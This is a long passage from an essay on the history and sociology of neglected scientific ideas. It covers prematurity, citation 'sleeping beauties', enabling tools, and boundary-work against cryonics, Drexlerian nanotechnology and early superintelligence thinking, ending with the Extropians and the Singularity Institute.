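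Physics has some clear cases. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) describes several papers that physicists hardly cited for decades. In 1947 Philip Wallace calculated how electrons would behave in graphene, a single layer of graphite, but his paper drew little attention for 56 years, until Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov found a way to make such layers. A 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete, but experimenters could not test its claims for about half a century. Like Feynman in his talk, these physicists all analysed something that the experiments of their day could not reach but that later ones conceivably could.

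### Stent's criterion

People often say a neglected idea was ahead of its time. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent tried to define the phrase in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972). He called a discovery premature if nobody could connect its implications to generally accepted knowledge "by a series of simple logical steps".

His main example was the discovery that genes consist of DNA. Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, has a dangerous form with a protective capsule and a harmless form without one. In 1928 Frederick Griffith found that dead bacteria of the dangerous form could make living harmless ones dangerous. Oswald Avery and two colleagues at the Rockefeller Institute purified the substance responsible, and in 1944 they identified it as DNA.

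Most geneticists could not see how DNA could carry hereditary information. The accepted theory was that it consisted of four chemical units repeating in a fixed order, which would make it as uninformative as a book that repeated one four-letter word. Proteins vary enormously, so biologists expected genes to be made of protein. According to *A Speculative History of DNA*, they thought of DNA as "boring".

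Stent claimed that geneticists could do little with Avery's paper, not that they had overlooked it. Of the 26 essays that leading geneticists wrote in 1950 for their field's fiftieth anniversary, only one discussed the finding at any length, and its author doubted that the DNA was pure.

Two later results supplied the missing steps. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units differ from species to species, so DNA was not a simple repeating chain. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infected bacteria, at least 80 per cent of its DNA entered the cell and at least 80 per cent of its protein stayed outside. Stent recalled that within months people were speculating about a genetic code.

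Avery's readers mostly lacked knowledge, whereas the tools explanation is largely about instruments. Wyatt (1975), in *Knowledge and Prematurity*, connected the two by proposing that a discovery can also be premature if scientists have no technical means of extending it. His example was penicillin, which Alexander Fleming persisted with but could not purify. People thought the purification problem worth solving only after another group of drugs, the sulphonamides, had made the idea of an antibiotic acceptable. This complicates the tools explanation, because a missing tool can result from neglect of an idea as well as cause it.

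Good, Feynman and Ettinger made proposals, not discoveries, but Hook (2021), in *Scientific Dissent*, applies Stent's criterion to any scientific claim or hypothesis. The three come out differently:

- **Feynman** was not premature in Stent's sense. His steps were short and started from accepted physics. He was premature in Wyatt's sense, because nobody had an instrument that could pick up an atom.
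- **Good** was premature in both senses, though only at the start of his argument. The steps from an ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion are simple. But his route to the first such machine went through Hebb's cell assemblies, which were themselves a hypothesis, and a network far larger than anyone could build.
- **Ettinger** fits Stent's criterion best. No accepted biology led from his briefly chilled hamsters to the revival of a corpse stored in liquid nitrogen.

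Ettinger's proposal is still premature by this test, more than sixty years later. Premature claims may also turn out to be false. One of Stent's examples from 1972 was a series of reports that an extract of a trained animal's tissue could transfer the animal's memories to an untrained one. He called the theory premature "whether true or false", and researchers later largely abandoned it.

### Is the criterion circular or vague?

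Stent himself raised the objection that the concept is circular. If "premature" only means that nobody appreciated a discovery until later, then prematurity can't explain the delay. He replied that the criterion concerns the state of knowledge, which one can examine without knowing how people received the claim. He argued that scientists can therefore apply it to current claims, as he did with memory transfer and extrasensory perception.

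This reply works. Physicists did little with Feynman's proposal although it followed easily from what they knew, so neglect is not the same thing as a lack of connection to existing knowledge. But the same example shows that Stent's criterion cannot account for all neglect.

A bigger problem is that the criterion is vague, because Stent did not say how many steps are too many or who decides whether they are simple. Glass (1974), in *The Long Neglect of Genetic Discoveries and the Criterion of Prematurity*, accepted the criterion and thought it explained three long delays in genetics, including the 35 years that Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance went unappreciated. But he rejected it for Avery's DNA work, the case Stent had built it on. Glass had attended a 1946 symposium where geneticists discussed that work with great interest. By 1951 researchers had transferred other traits in the same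 way and found similar effects in other bacteria. He thought eight years was fast for overturning such a basic belief, and that geneticists mainly wanted evidence that the finding was general.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg also remembered it differently from Stent. His *Reply to H. V. Wyatt* (1972) recalls that in his first laboratory project he tried to repeat Avery's result in a mould, and suggests that geneticists sometimes left out the citation because everybody knew the work. Other scientists had cited Avery's 1944 paper more than three hundred times by 1954, according to the National Library of Medicine's *After the Discovery*, and reading that paper made Chargaff switch his laboratory to DNA.

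So Stent probably exaggerated the neglect. The disagreement is partly about whose accepted knowledge counts, which is why Hook adds "in a field" to the definition. Microbiologists quickly repeated Avery's work in other bacteria. Most geneticists studied plants and animals, had no training in biochemistry and could not judge the objection about purity. A finding can therefore be premature for one group and useful to another in the same year. Hook's *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a 2002 collection of responses to Stent, did not produce agreement on prematurity among its contributors, according to the historian of science Stephen Brush.

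For the three technologies, this means asking which specialists could have taken the next step. For cryonics, they were the biologists who froze living tissue, who were well placed to see how much was missing.

### Discoveries that could have come earlier

If missing tools were the whole explanation, scientists would make discoveries soon after they became possible. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery*, argue that this is not always so. They call a discovery "postmature" if it passes three tests:

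1. Scientists could have made it earlier with methods they already had.
2. They would have understood it.
3. They could have appreciated what it implied.

Their example is Lederberg's own discovery, with Edward Tatum in 1946, that bacteria can exchange genes by a kind of mating. Zuckerman and Lederberg think the experiment was possible in principle by 1908, when another researcher had used drug resistance to mark bacterial strains. But bacteriologists had believed since the 1870s that bacteria reproduce only by splitting, and had even named them "fission fungi". They attributed apparent changes in a strain to contamination. Geneticists preferred to work on larger organisms, so neither group took up the question.

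Lederberg was judging the timing of his own work, and the 1908 date may be too early. Only about one in twenty strains of the bacterium he used would have shown any mating with the techniques of 1946. An earlier researcher could easily have picked the wrong strain, found no mating and confirmed the usual belief.

Zuckerman and Lederberg also disagree with Stent in holding that people can recognise premature and postmature discoveries only in retrospect. Both sides have a point, because a scientist can tell today that a claim has no connection to accepted knowledge, but not whether it is a discovery or a mistake.

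The line between the two categories is not sharp. In 1934 Ida Noddack suggested that Enrico Fermi had split the atomic nucleus without realising it. Hook lists her suggestion as premature, and it fits Stent's definition because physicists had no theory of how a nucleus could break apart. Yet chemists could have tested it with methods much like those that revealed fission four years later.

### Twenty-two million papers

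Individual cases of delayed recognition don't show how common it is. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, spent years collecting examples and ended up doubting that there were many. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, looked at 450,000 papers from 1980 and found only 60, or 1.3 in every 10,000, that scientists rarely cited for five years and then cited heavily in the next fifteen.

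Their method depended on thresholds for what counted as rarely and heavily, and it missed papers that waited longer than twenty years. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided thresholds by giving every paper a score, the "beauty coefficient" *B*. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its peak year, and measured how far the real figures fell below the line. If *c*(*t*) is the number of citations in year *t*, and *m* is the peak year, the line is

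*L*(*t*) = *c*(0) + [*c*(*m*) − *c*(0)] × *t*/*m*

and the score is

*B* = the sum, from *t* = 0 to *t* = *m*, of [*L*(*t*) − *c*(*t*)] / max(1, *c*(*t*)).

The bottom part of the fraction reduces the score for years in which the paper already had several citations. Here is an invented paper that reaches its peak of ten citations after five years:

| Year | Citations | Height of the line | Added to *B* |
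|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The total is 14. A paper whose citations rose steadily along the line would score zero, and one with no citations for twenty years and then a peak of a hundred would score 950.

Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for 22,379,244 papers from the natural and social sciences, some more than a century old. The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper on how substances in a solution stick to surfaces, which chemists began citing heavily in about 2002. The Einstein paper scored 2,258 and came fourteenth. The scores were continuous, with no gap between the sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and Ke and colleagues concluded that delayed recognition was far from exceptional.

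How common delayed recognition looks depends on how much delay counts. Modest delay is common, since more than 200,000 papers, the top 1 per cent, score about 33 or higher. A paper could reach that score with no citations for ten years and then eight in its peak year. The top 1,000 papers, which score about 318 or more, are only one in 22,000, so Glänzel and Garfield were right to call dramatic cases rare.

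Garfield's own 1980 paper on delayed recognition received only ten citations from other people in 25 years, according to *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025). It counts as a sleeping beauty under the rules of Anthony van Raan, who coined the term in 2004, but not under Garfield's, so the label can depend on the definition used. Citations picked up after van Raan gave the subject a memorable name, which suggests that interest can revive without a new instrument.

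Among the top 1,000 papers, about 80 per cent got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Ke and colleagues suggest that a new community had suddenly found each of these papers relevant. In 1977, for example, the anthropologist Wayne Zachary described a split in a small social group. Few people cited his paper for about thirty years, until network researchers adopted his data as a standard test for their methods.

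New techniques could well explain many of these moves between fields. Several of the top 15 papers concern wetting, tiny metal particles or graphite oxide, and their citations took off between 1997 and 2007, as research on very small structures grew. *Do younger Sleeping Beauties prefer a technological prince* cites an earlier finding that more than half the sleeping beauties in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science were application-oriented.

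But Ke and colleagues did not establish the causes, and wrote that finding the general mechanism would take further work. They did rule out two simple explanations. When they shuffled the citations in physics at random, the highest score was 30, against more than 1,700 in the real data. A model in which papers gain citations in proportion to those they already have did not reproduce the real scores either.

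A paper could also get a large share of its citations from outside its own discipline because that discipline had shunned it, or because an enthusiast had promoted it elsewhere. The Einstein paper is some evidence against the first explanation, since nobody could have thought Einstein was an outsider. The study is also of limited use for the three technologies, because Ke and colleagues counted citations to journal papers, while Ettinger and Drexler reached most of their readers through books, and Feynman through a talk.

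### The microscope, the worm and the graphics card

Each of the three technologies has at least one plausible enabling tool or piece of evidence. For building with atoms, it is the scanning tunnelling microscope, which Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer developed at IBM's laboratory near Zurich in 1981. A sharp metal tip passes about a nanometre or less above a conducting surface. Electrons cross the gap by quantum tunnelling, and the current falls roughly tenfold for each extra tenth of a nanometre. A circuit raises and lowers the tip to hold the current steady, so the tip's path traces the bumps made by individual atoms.

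The same tip can move atoms. Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer, at IBM in California, published the first controlled demonstration in 1990. They cooled a nickel surface to 4 degrees above absolute zero and scattered xenon atoms over it. To move an atom, they lowered the tip over it until the attraction between the two was strong enough to drag the atom along, pulled it into place and raised the tip. They spelled "IBM" with 35 atoms.

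This was the instrument Feynman had lacked, and it let researchers explore his question about arranging atoms through a series of experiments. It helped less with Drexler's plan, because the plan needed strong bonds and xenon barely sticks to nickel. The Ottawa group's work with carbon came 36 years later. Drexler's protein route depended on other tools, first ways of making genes to order and much later AI.

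Research on ageing advanced through new evidence more than new tools. In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon and colleagues in San Francisco reported that worms with a mutation in a single gene, *daf-2*, lived more than twice as long as normal worms. The effect disappeared if the worms also lacked a working copy of another gene, *daf-16*. So the long life depended on a particular genetic pathway, which biologists could study by their usual method of disabling one gene at a time. In 1997 another group found that *daf-2* carries the instructions for a protein resembling the human insulin receptor. That linked ageing to well-understood hormones by the sort of simple steps that Stent had in mind.

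The experiment needed little more than dishes of worms and someone to count the survivors. Biologists had known of *daf-2* mutants since about 1981, because the gene also controls whether young worms enter a dormant state when food is short. Michael Klass had reported other long-lived mutants in 1983, but thought most of them lived longer only because they ate less. In 1988 David Friedman and Thomas Johnson traced the long life of one of his strains to a gene they called *age-1*.

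Kenyon's discovery therefore looks postmature by about a decade. It could not have come much more than a decade earlier, because the worm became a standard animal for genetics only in the 1970s. Missing tools are a good explanation for the lack of progress when Ettinger was writing, but a poor one for the 1980s. The worm research also did not advance cryonics, and Glass's point about generality applies strongly to it, because some later results in mice have carried over poorly to people.

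The tools explanation works best for machine intelligence. Good expected a very large neural network, and by 1986 backpropagation was a widely known method of training networks with several layers. It calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. Most of the arithmetic is multiplication that can be done in parallel, and graphics processors, originally designed for video games, can do thousands of multiplications at once.

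In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a network with 60 million adjustable numbers on 1.2 million photographs. The training took five or six days on two graphics cards, which sold for about $500 each. In a contest to identify objects in photographs, the correct answer was missing from the network's top five guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Researchers across the field switched to similar methods within a few years.

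Nobody could have done this in the 1960s. The training took about 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. An IBM 7090, a leading scientific computer when Good was writing, performed perhaps 100,000 a second, so it would have needed about 150,000 years. Its main memory held 32,768 numbers, far too few to store the network. The photographs weren't available either, since researchers had gathered them from the internet.

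None of these advances came from people trying to carry out the early proposals. Binnig and Rohrer wanted to study thin insulating layers, biologists first collected *daf-2* mutants to study dormant larvae, and graphics processors came from the games industry. Good could not have bought a graphics processor in 1965 even if he had found his £100 million, because none existed. This supports the view that the early writers and their critics could do little but wait.

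However, the lack of hardware is a better excuse for engineers than for everyone else. Solomonoff's analysis of an intelligence explosion needed only pencil and paper. Chalmers published his premises in 2010, but they did not depend on deep learning, and a philosopher could have written most of them in 1965. The association that Good proposed in 1970 to discuss the dangers needed only members and a place to meet.

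## The view that reputation and professional boundaries kept the ideas out

Good's association would also have needed scientists who were willing to support it publicly. Scientists depend on one another for jobs, grants and publication, so studying an idea can damage a career even if the research costs nothing. If that risk was high enough, people with the right skills would have avoided the subject even when there was useful work to do.

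The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists decide who counts as one of them. Philosophers had looked for some feature that all science has and nothing else does, without much success. Gieryn looked instead at what scientists do when they have to draw the line in practice. In boundary work, they pick out certain features of science, such as its methods or values, and use them in public to mark some other activity as non-science. He expected this when scientists want to:

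- expand into territory that another profession claims
- keep authority and money for themselves, by labelling rivals "pseudo", "deviant" or "amateur"
- protect their independence, by blaming outsiders for the consequences of scientific work.

Scientists emphasize different features of science depending on the rival they face. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall wanted public money for science, and both the church and practical engineers stood in his way. He described science as factual and useful when arguing against the church, but as abstract and theoretical when arguing against the engineers.

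Among Gieryn's examples, the closest parallel to the three technologies is phrenology, the reading of character from bumps on the skull. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh its leading advocate, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a scientist. Anatomists replied that his theories were too vague to test and that he relied on public opinion rather than expert judgement. The philosopher William Hamilton took measurements that contradicted one of Combe's claims about the brain, and Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. He compared himself to Galileo. The university refused him a professorship, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. Physiologists later adopted a few phrenological ideas without accepting Combe as a scientist.

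Phrenology was mostly wrong, so exclusion is no sign that the excluded person has a good idea. It also doesn't show that the people doing the excluding are insincere. The anatomists had careers to protect, but they also had better evidence.

### Cryobiologists and cryonicists

Cryobiologists study living things at low temperatures, so they were the natural judges of Ettinger's proposal. *Cold War*, by Mike Darwin (1991), is the fullest account of how they treated its supporters, of whom he was one. He warned readers that he was one of the war's "generals" and was writing long before it was over.

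Cryobiologists and cryonics societies were on fairly good terms at first. When the Cryonics Society of New York had to freeze its first patient at short notice in July 1968, its secretary telephoned the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe, who gave advice on temperatures and protective chemicals. In March 1969 five cryobiologists sat on a scientific advisory council for the cryonics societies. Rowe later became one of the harshest critics of cryonics, and often said that reviving a frozen person would be like turning hamburger back into a cow.

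Darwin describes a series of measures against cryonicists, but the evidence for them varies a good deal:

| What cryobiologists did, according to Darwin | Date | Evidence he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed colleagues to leave the advisory council | By about 1970 | Mainly one member's recollections |
| Threatened to boycott the maker of storage vessels for frozen bodies | Late 1970s | An anonymous manager at the company |
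| Urged a California funeral board to investigate cryonics | 1980 | The letter itself |
| Threatened to dismiss a researcher who had signed up to be frozen | 1981 | No source named |
| Changed the bylaws of the Society for Cryobiology to keep cryonicists out | 1982 | The text of the bylaw |
| Refused to publish two research abstracts | 1985 | Minutes of the society's board |

The clearest case is the bylaw that let the society's governors refuse or expel anyone who promoted "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation". About 180 of some 395 members voted, and 92 per cent of those voting approved the new bylaws, according to *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010), which reproduces documents from the website of Alcor, a cryonics organisation. An accompanying policy statement called freezing a dead body "an act of faith, not science". Earlier drafts had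 gone further, and one put the chance of revival at zero and called the practice "an act more of fraud than of faith". The final version dropped the word "fraud" after Darwin threatened to sue.

Darwin suggests several motives for the bylaw. Members of the public often confused cryobiology with cryonics and rang cryobiologists to ask about being frozen. Cryonics also attracted far more press coverage. In 1989 David Pegg, a leading researcher on preserving organs, complained that the media ignored his serious work in favour of "the macabre lunacy of the cadaver freezers". One cryobiologist told Darwin that the bylaw was partly a reaction to a slide show Darwin had given at the society's 1981 meeting. About fifteen people attended, and rumours soon spread that he had shown pictures of heads being cut off.

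The abstracts are the best evidence that the society was judging people as well as claims. They described experiments on cooling dogs and replacing their blood, and had nothing to do with reviving the dead. The researchers had already presented the work at the society's annual meeting and had agreed not to mention their cryonics affiliations. The board voted ten to nil, with one abstention, not to publish the abstracts, on the grounds that publication would be "detrimental to the Society". An officer later said on television that reviewers had found that the work was not bona fide science, but that reason does not appear in the minutes.

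About a year later one of the directors, Peter Mazur, asked the society's lawyer for advice and sorted the "body-freezers" into three groups. He was not much concerned about people who supported cryonics privately and otherwise behaved as ordinary cryobiologists. He wrote that the most troublesome were publicly known cryonicists who submitted scientifically adequate work on freezing, because they also published pseudoscience. He feared that any association with them would harm cryobiologists' careers and drive members away. This is Gieryn's second kind of boundary work.

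Cryonicists have also tried to move the boundary. Combe invited the public to judge phrenology for themselves, but the *Scientists' Open Letter on Cryonics* appeals to its signatories' credentials. It calls cryonics "a legitimate science-based endeavor" and advertises their affiliations with MIT, Harvard, NASA and Cambridge.

### Publicity before experiments

Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, compared cryonics with molecular manufacturing as part of a study of how young fields grow. Both had grown very slowly. Companies had frozen only about 250 people since the 1960s, and molecular manufacturing had attracted little money or scientific interest. He thought that the advocates might have made their own position worse, in three stages:

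1. They wrote for the general public before doing much technical work. The resulting publicity irritated scientists in neighbouring fields, some of whom wrongly supposed that it had brought in a lot of money.
2. They were dismissive of those neighbouring fields, from which they could most easily have recruited researchers.
3. The neighbours, cryobiologists in one case and chemists in the other, responded with boundary work to keep them out.

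The first stage fits Ettinger well, since he published a popular book before anyone had frozen a person. It fits Drexler less well, because his paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* came out five years before *Engines of Creation*, although his detailed technical book came out six years after *Engines*.

The order of the second and third stages is doubtful for cryonics. Darwin says that cryonicists' criticism of cryobiologists stayed mild until the mid-1970s and became aggressive only in the 1980s, after years of being attacked. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, much of the disparagement resulted from exclusion rather than causing it. Rowe's friendly advice in 1968, four years after Ettinger's book, also suggests that publicity alone was not enough to start the quarrel.

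Muehlhauser was very unsure whether any of this made much difference. He allowed that doubts about whether the technologies would work might entirely explain the slow growth. He also relied on Darwin for most of his information about the measures against cryonicists, and noted that Darwin, as a cryonicist, might be biased.

The dates support his caution. The harshest measures came in the 1980s, when cryonics had already been growing slowly for well over a decade. Darwin himself says growth was slow in the early years partly because cryonicists had almost no money. In 1974 a cryobiologist proposed research to test and improve their methods, but they turned it down because they could not pay for it. He thinks cryobiologists would have tolerated cryonics, or at least kept quiet, if it had brought in substantial research funds, but without that money an association with it could only hurt them.

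Exclusion may have mattered more later. Darwin claims that cryobiologists who secretly supported cronics made most of the practical progress in preserving organs. If so, the society was threatening some of the people best able to test Ettinger's third premise, that freezing preserves enough of the brain. Darwin's claim is hard to check because the support was secret.

### Drexler and the word "nanotechnology"

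Researchers who worked on very small structures distanced themselves from Eric Drexler, though no formal rule excluded him, and the US government built its nanotechnology programme around other work.

Stan Williams, who founded a research group at Hewlett-Packard, told Toumey that he had named it "Quantum Science Research" to avoid the negative connotations of "nanotechnology", which he blamed on Drexler. He said that for about fifteen years the hype and anxiety that followed Drexler's claims had been the biggest obstacle he faced when presenting his work in public. He and his colleagues eventually had to adopt the word "nanotechnology" because everyone else was using it. Don Eigler, who had spelled "IBM" in xenon atoms, said that every practising scientist he knew thought Drexler's contributions "wrong at best, dangerous at worse".

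These comments show how unpopular Drexler had become by about 2005, but not why. Williams was complaining about exaggerated expectations, which are a real problem for a scientist who has to disappoint people. Eigler was partly judging whether the ideas were correct. Not everybody had always been hostile. Richard Smalley once called himself a fan of Drexler and gave copies of his books to influential people at Rice University, and Heinrich Rohrer, the co-inventor of the scanning tunnelling microscope, once invited him to IBM's Zurich laboratory.

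President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, in a speech that quoted Feynman on arranging atoms one by one. Three months later the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* about machines that copy themselves, the danger Drexler had described in 1986. According to Drexler, the programme's leaders worried that the public would fear nanotechnology, so they said molecular manufacturing was not feasible. He thought this came close to an attempt to suppress research on molecular manufacturing.

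If he is right about the motive, this was boundary work of Gieryn's third kind, because the leaders protected their programme by assigning the frightening part to an outsider. But they may also have believed what they said. Smalley and other prominent chemists had technical objections to assemblers, and Muehlhauser describes the chemistry and materials science that the programme favoured as more feasible. A government that wanted results within a few years would probably have chosen the same work even if Drexler had been popular.

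Congress's handling of molecular manufacturing is somewhat stronger evidence of exclusion. In 2003 the House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of the subject. The final law, which led to the 2006 review, called instead for a study of self-assembly, which chemists were already doing. Even a practical funder could have paid for one study of Drexler's proposals.

Drexler's ideas met less resistance in protein design, where they led to experiments that people could do. Carl Pabo closely followed several of his suggestions in a 1983 article in *Nature*, and later told Toumey that Drexler had been a key source of motivation. Like the physiologists who borrowed from phrenology, scientists could use part of a programme without accepting the rest of it or its author.

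### Respectable research on ageing

Biologists of ageing had to deal with their own subject's disreputable past. The trade in gland treatments had continued after it lost scientific support. In the United States, John Brinkley implanted goat glands in thousands of patients before Kansas revoked his medical licence in 1930. After that, biologists who talked about lengthening life risked sounding like salesmen.

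American researchers on ageing spent decades winning back scientific respectability and public money. President Nixon vetoed a bill for a separate research institute in 1972, and Congress did not create the National Institute on Aging until 1974. Its first director, Robert Butler, gave priority to Alzheimer's disease, partly because politicians were more willing to fund research on a disease than on ageing in general.

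In the 1990s a new industry began selling hormones and supplements as treatments for ageing, and biologists campaigned against it. In 2002, 51 scientists declared that no product on the market had been shown to slow, stop or reverse ageing in people. In *The war on "anti-aging medicine"*, the gerontologist Robert Binstock (2003) interpreted the campaign as boundary work. He argued that established researchers were largely trying to preserve their "hard-won scientific and political legitimacy" and the funding for their work on the basic biology of ageing.

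Scientists could have had the motives Binstock describes and still have been right. The products lacked good evidence, and some could do harm, so scientists had a reason to criticize them besides self-interest.

The campaign may still have made it harder to discuss serious proposals. De Grey published in journals and sold no pills, but when 28 researchers dismissed his programme in 2005, they wrote as if no informed scientist could take it seriously. Even so, the boundary did not keep out research on longer life, as the National Institute on Aging's drug tests in mice show. Biologists could work on the problem if they promised less and chose their words carefully, much as Stambler describes.

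### Why AI researchers stopped discussing Good's machine

Boundary work is harder to find for superintelligence. I. J. Good was an eminent academic and remained one after publishing his paper. Chalmers writes that the paper was largely unappreciated at the time, and that later discussion took place mainly in internet forums, popular books and workshops outside universities. He suggests that the "highly speculative flavour" of the idea may have put academics off.

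Reputation and professional boundaries can't be the whole explanation, because academics who worked on AI speculated freely in the 1950s and 1960s and did very well. In 1960 Herbert Simon said that machines would be able to replace people in every role in an organisation in much less than 25 years. He and three other AI specialists were among the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Philosophers speculated too. From the 1960s to the 1990s they argued at length about whether a computer could have a mind, but they rarely asked what would happen if one became much more intelligent than they were.

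The failure of forecasts like Simon's may also have made long-range talk embarrassing. Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI and traced many old predictions to their sources. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the medium term. One collection of forecasts contains only three from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz.

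Some researchers were anxious about their reputation. Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". In 1984 he chaired a discussion in which senior researchers warned that high expectations could end in disaster, or an "AI winter". He asked his colleagues to prevent it "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public", and such self-discipline would make it unnecessary to expel anyone from the field.

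The historian Thomas Haigh shows in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that AI was growing quickly in the 1970s. Popular histories often date an earlier AI winter to between 1974 and 1980, when funding supposedly collapsed. Haigh counted members of the AI special interest group in the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978 it had 3,500, or one in eleven of the association's members. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977.

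Membership takes little commitment, and Haigh allows that the few laboratories that depended on large military contracts may have suffered. But the number of AI researchers was rising as the number of published forecasts fell, so his figures rule out the simplest explanation for the silence, that no researchers were left to make forecasts. This fits the view that failed predictions had discredited a topic but not the whole field.

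It also fits two explanations that have little to do with reputation. Researchers may have stopped predicting human-level AI because they had found out how hard it was. Programs that worked on simplified problems often failed on larger ones. Funding also led them towards narrower goals. From 1973 the Pentagon's research agency could fund only work of direct military relevance. In the 1980s companies were buying "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on one type of problem. One was saving the computer maker DEC about $40 million a year by 1986.

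A 1972 survey gives some reason to think that discouragement was not the only cause. Of the 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed, all working in or near AI, nearly six in ten expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 50 years. So when the quiet period began, most of them still thought such machines might arrive in their own or their children's lifetimes, which would seem a good reason to discuss the consequences. Muehlhauser knew of no similar survey between 1972 and 2005, so it is unclear how long this opinion lasted.

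The collection of forecasts is also a weak guide. Its compilers worked for an institute concerned with superintelligence, and Muehlhauser thought that searchers with other contacts might have found different examples. The true number may therefore be higher than three, but it would have to be much higher to change the conclusion much.

### Whether the scientists were right

Perhaps scientists kept these ideas out because the ideas were bad, or at least had too little support to be worth studying. This objection is strongest for cryonics. The Society for Cryobiology said in 1982 that nobody knew how to revive a frozen mammal, which is still true. Even single organs proved much harder to preserve than people had hoped. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* explains that most of the cells in a frozen kidney can survive thawing, but the kidney fails because ice has torn the connections between the cells.

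But the draft that gave revival a zero chance went beyond the evidence. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, McKenzie (2026) surveyed 334 American physicians. Their median estimate was a 25.5 per cent chance that preservation under ideal conditions could keep enough information in the brain for future revival, though nearly half still found revival implausible. Few physicians are experts on freezing, real conditions are rarely ideal, and revival would require more than keeping the information. So the survey is weak evidence about whether cryonics works, but it suggests that a doctor can take the question seriously without being a crank.

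Gunther Stent defended neglect on more general grounds. Scientists receive far more strange claims than they could investigate, and most are wrong. If they followed up every one that had no connection to accepted knowledge, they would get little else done. Ignoring such claims prevents this, but it also means neglecting a few good ideas for a while.

He drew support from the chemist Michael Polanyi. During the First World War, Polanyi proposed a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces. He had good experimental evidence, but the theory conflicted with what physicists then believed about the forces between molecules, and leading authorities rejected it. Quantum mechanics removed the conflict in about 1930. Polanyi still thought his critics had behaved properly. He argued that journals that printed everything would soon be worthless, so scientists have to enforce some orthodoxy and accept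 that they will sometimes be wrong.

Stent's argument is about saving time and attention. It is a good defence of the people who read Good's paper and went back to their own work, and of a funder who looked at Drexler's plans and preferred to pay for something nearer completion. It does not justify punishing people for studying an idea. The Society for Cryobiology put a good deal of time and attention into drafting statements, balloting its members and consulting lawyers, more than it would have needed to print two abstracts about dogs.

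It can be hard to separate neglect from punishment. Polanyi believed he would have ruined his career if he had kept defending his theory and had not had more acceptable work to publish. No one needed to threaten him, because a young scientist can work out that pursuing an idea the whole field considers ridiculous will probably harm their prospects.

The cryobiologists could fairly reply that Polanyi never charged anyone for his theory, while cryonics organisations were asking people to commit tens of thousands of dollars to a procedure that might well be useless. The public also sometimes mistook cryonicists for cryobiologists. These are good reasons for a professional society to issue a warning, and perhaps to insist that members don't use its name to sell the service, but they don't justify rejecting sound experiments because of who did them.

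The society eventually adopted roughly this position. In December 2017 it removed its rule against cryonicists, after 35 years. In a 2018 statement the society still placed cryonics outside science, calling it "an act of speculation or hope", but it no longer threatens to expel members for promoting cryonics.

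## The view that organisers and patrons brought the ideas back

People shut out of a profession can still meet, publish and raise money on their own. On this view, small groups of enthusiasts kept the ideas alive through the quiet years, and the ideas returned when patrons paid a few of them to work on the ideas full time.

The best argument for this view starts from how universities get money for research. Anders Sandberg worked for most of his career at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-term prospects. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) writes that academic funders prefer research that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in some discipline. A new subject has none of these, so researchers can't get the grants they need to establish it as a field. A patron who doesn't ask for a track record can fund that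 early work. The association that I. J. Good proposed in 1970 had no such patron.

### From a mailing list to Oxford

The Extropians wanted to radically improve human bodies, minds and lifespans. They gathered around a magazine that the philosopher Max More helped start in 1988, and later around an email list. They expected great advances in computing, nanotechnology and life extension, and discussed all three as parts of the same future. Nick Bostrom, then a student in Sweden, joined the list in the 1990s, as did Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

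In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with money from a couple named Brian and Sabine Atkins. He wanted to speed up the development of AI, but soon began to worry that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous, and by 2005 the institute was working mainly on that danger. From 2006 it ran conferences called Singularity Summits, with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. The institute stayed small, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in Berkeley.

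The summits reached people the mailing list had not. David Chalmers wrote his 2010 paper on the intelligence explosion after the organisers invited him to speak. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Thiel through the 2010 summit, and he became one of the first investors in their company, DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

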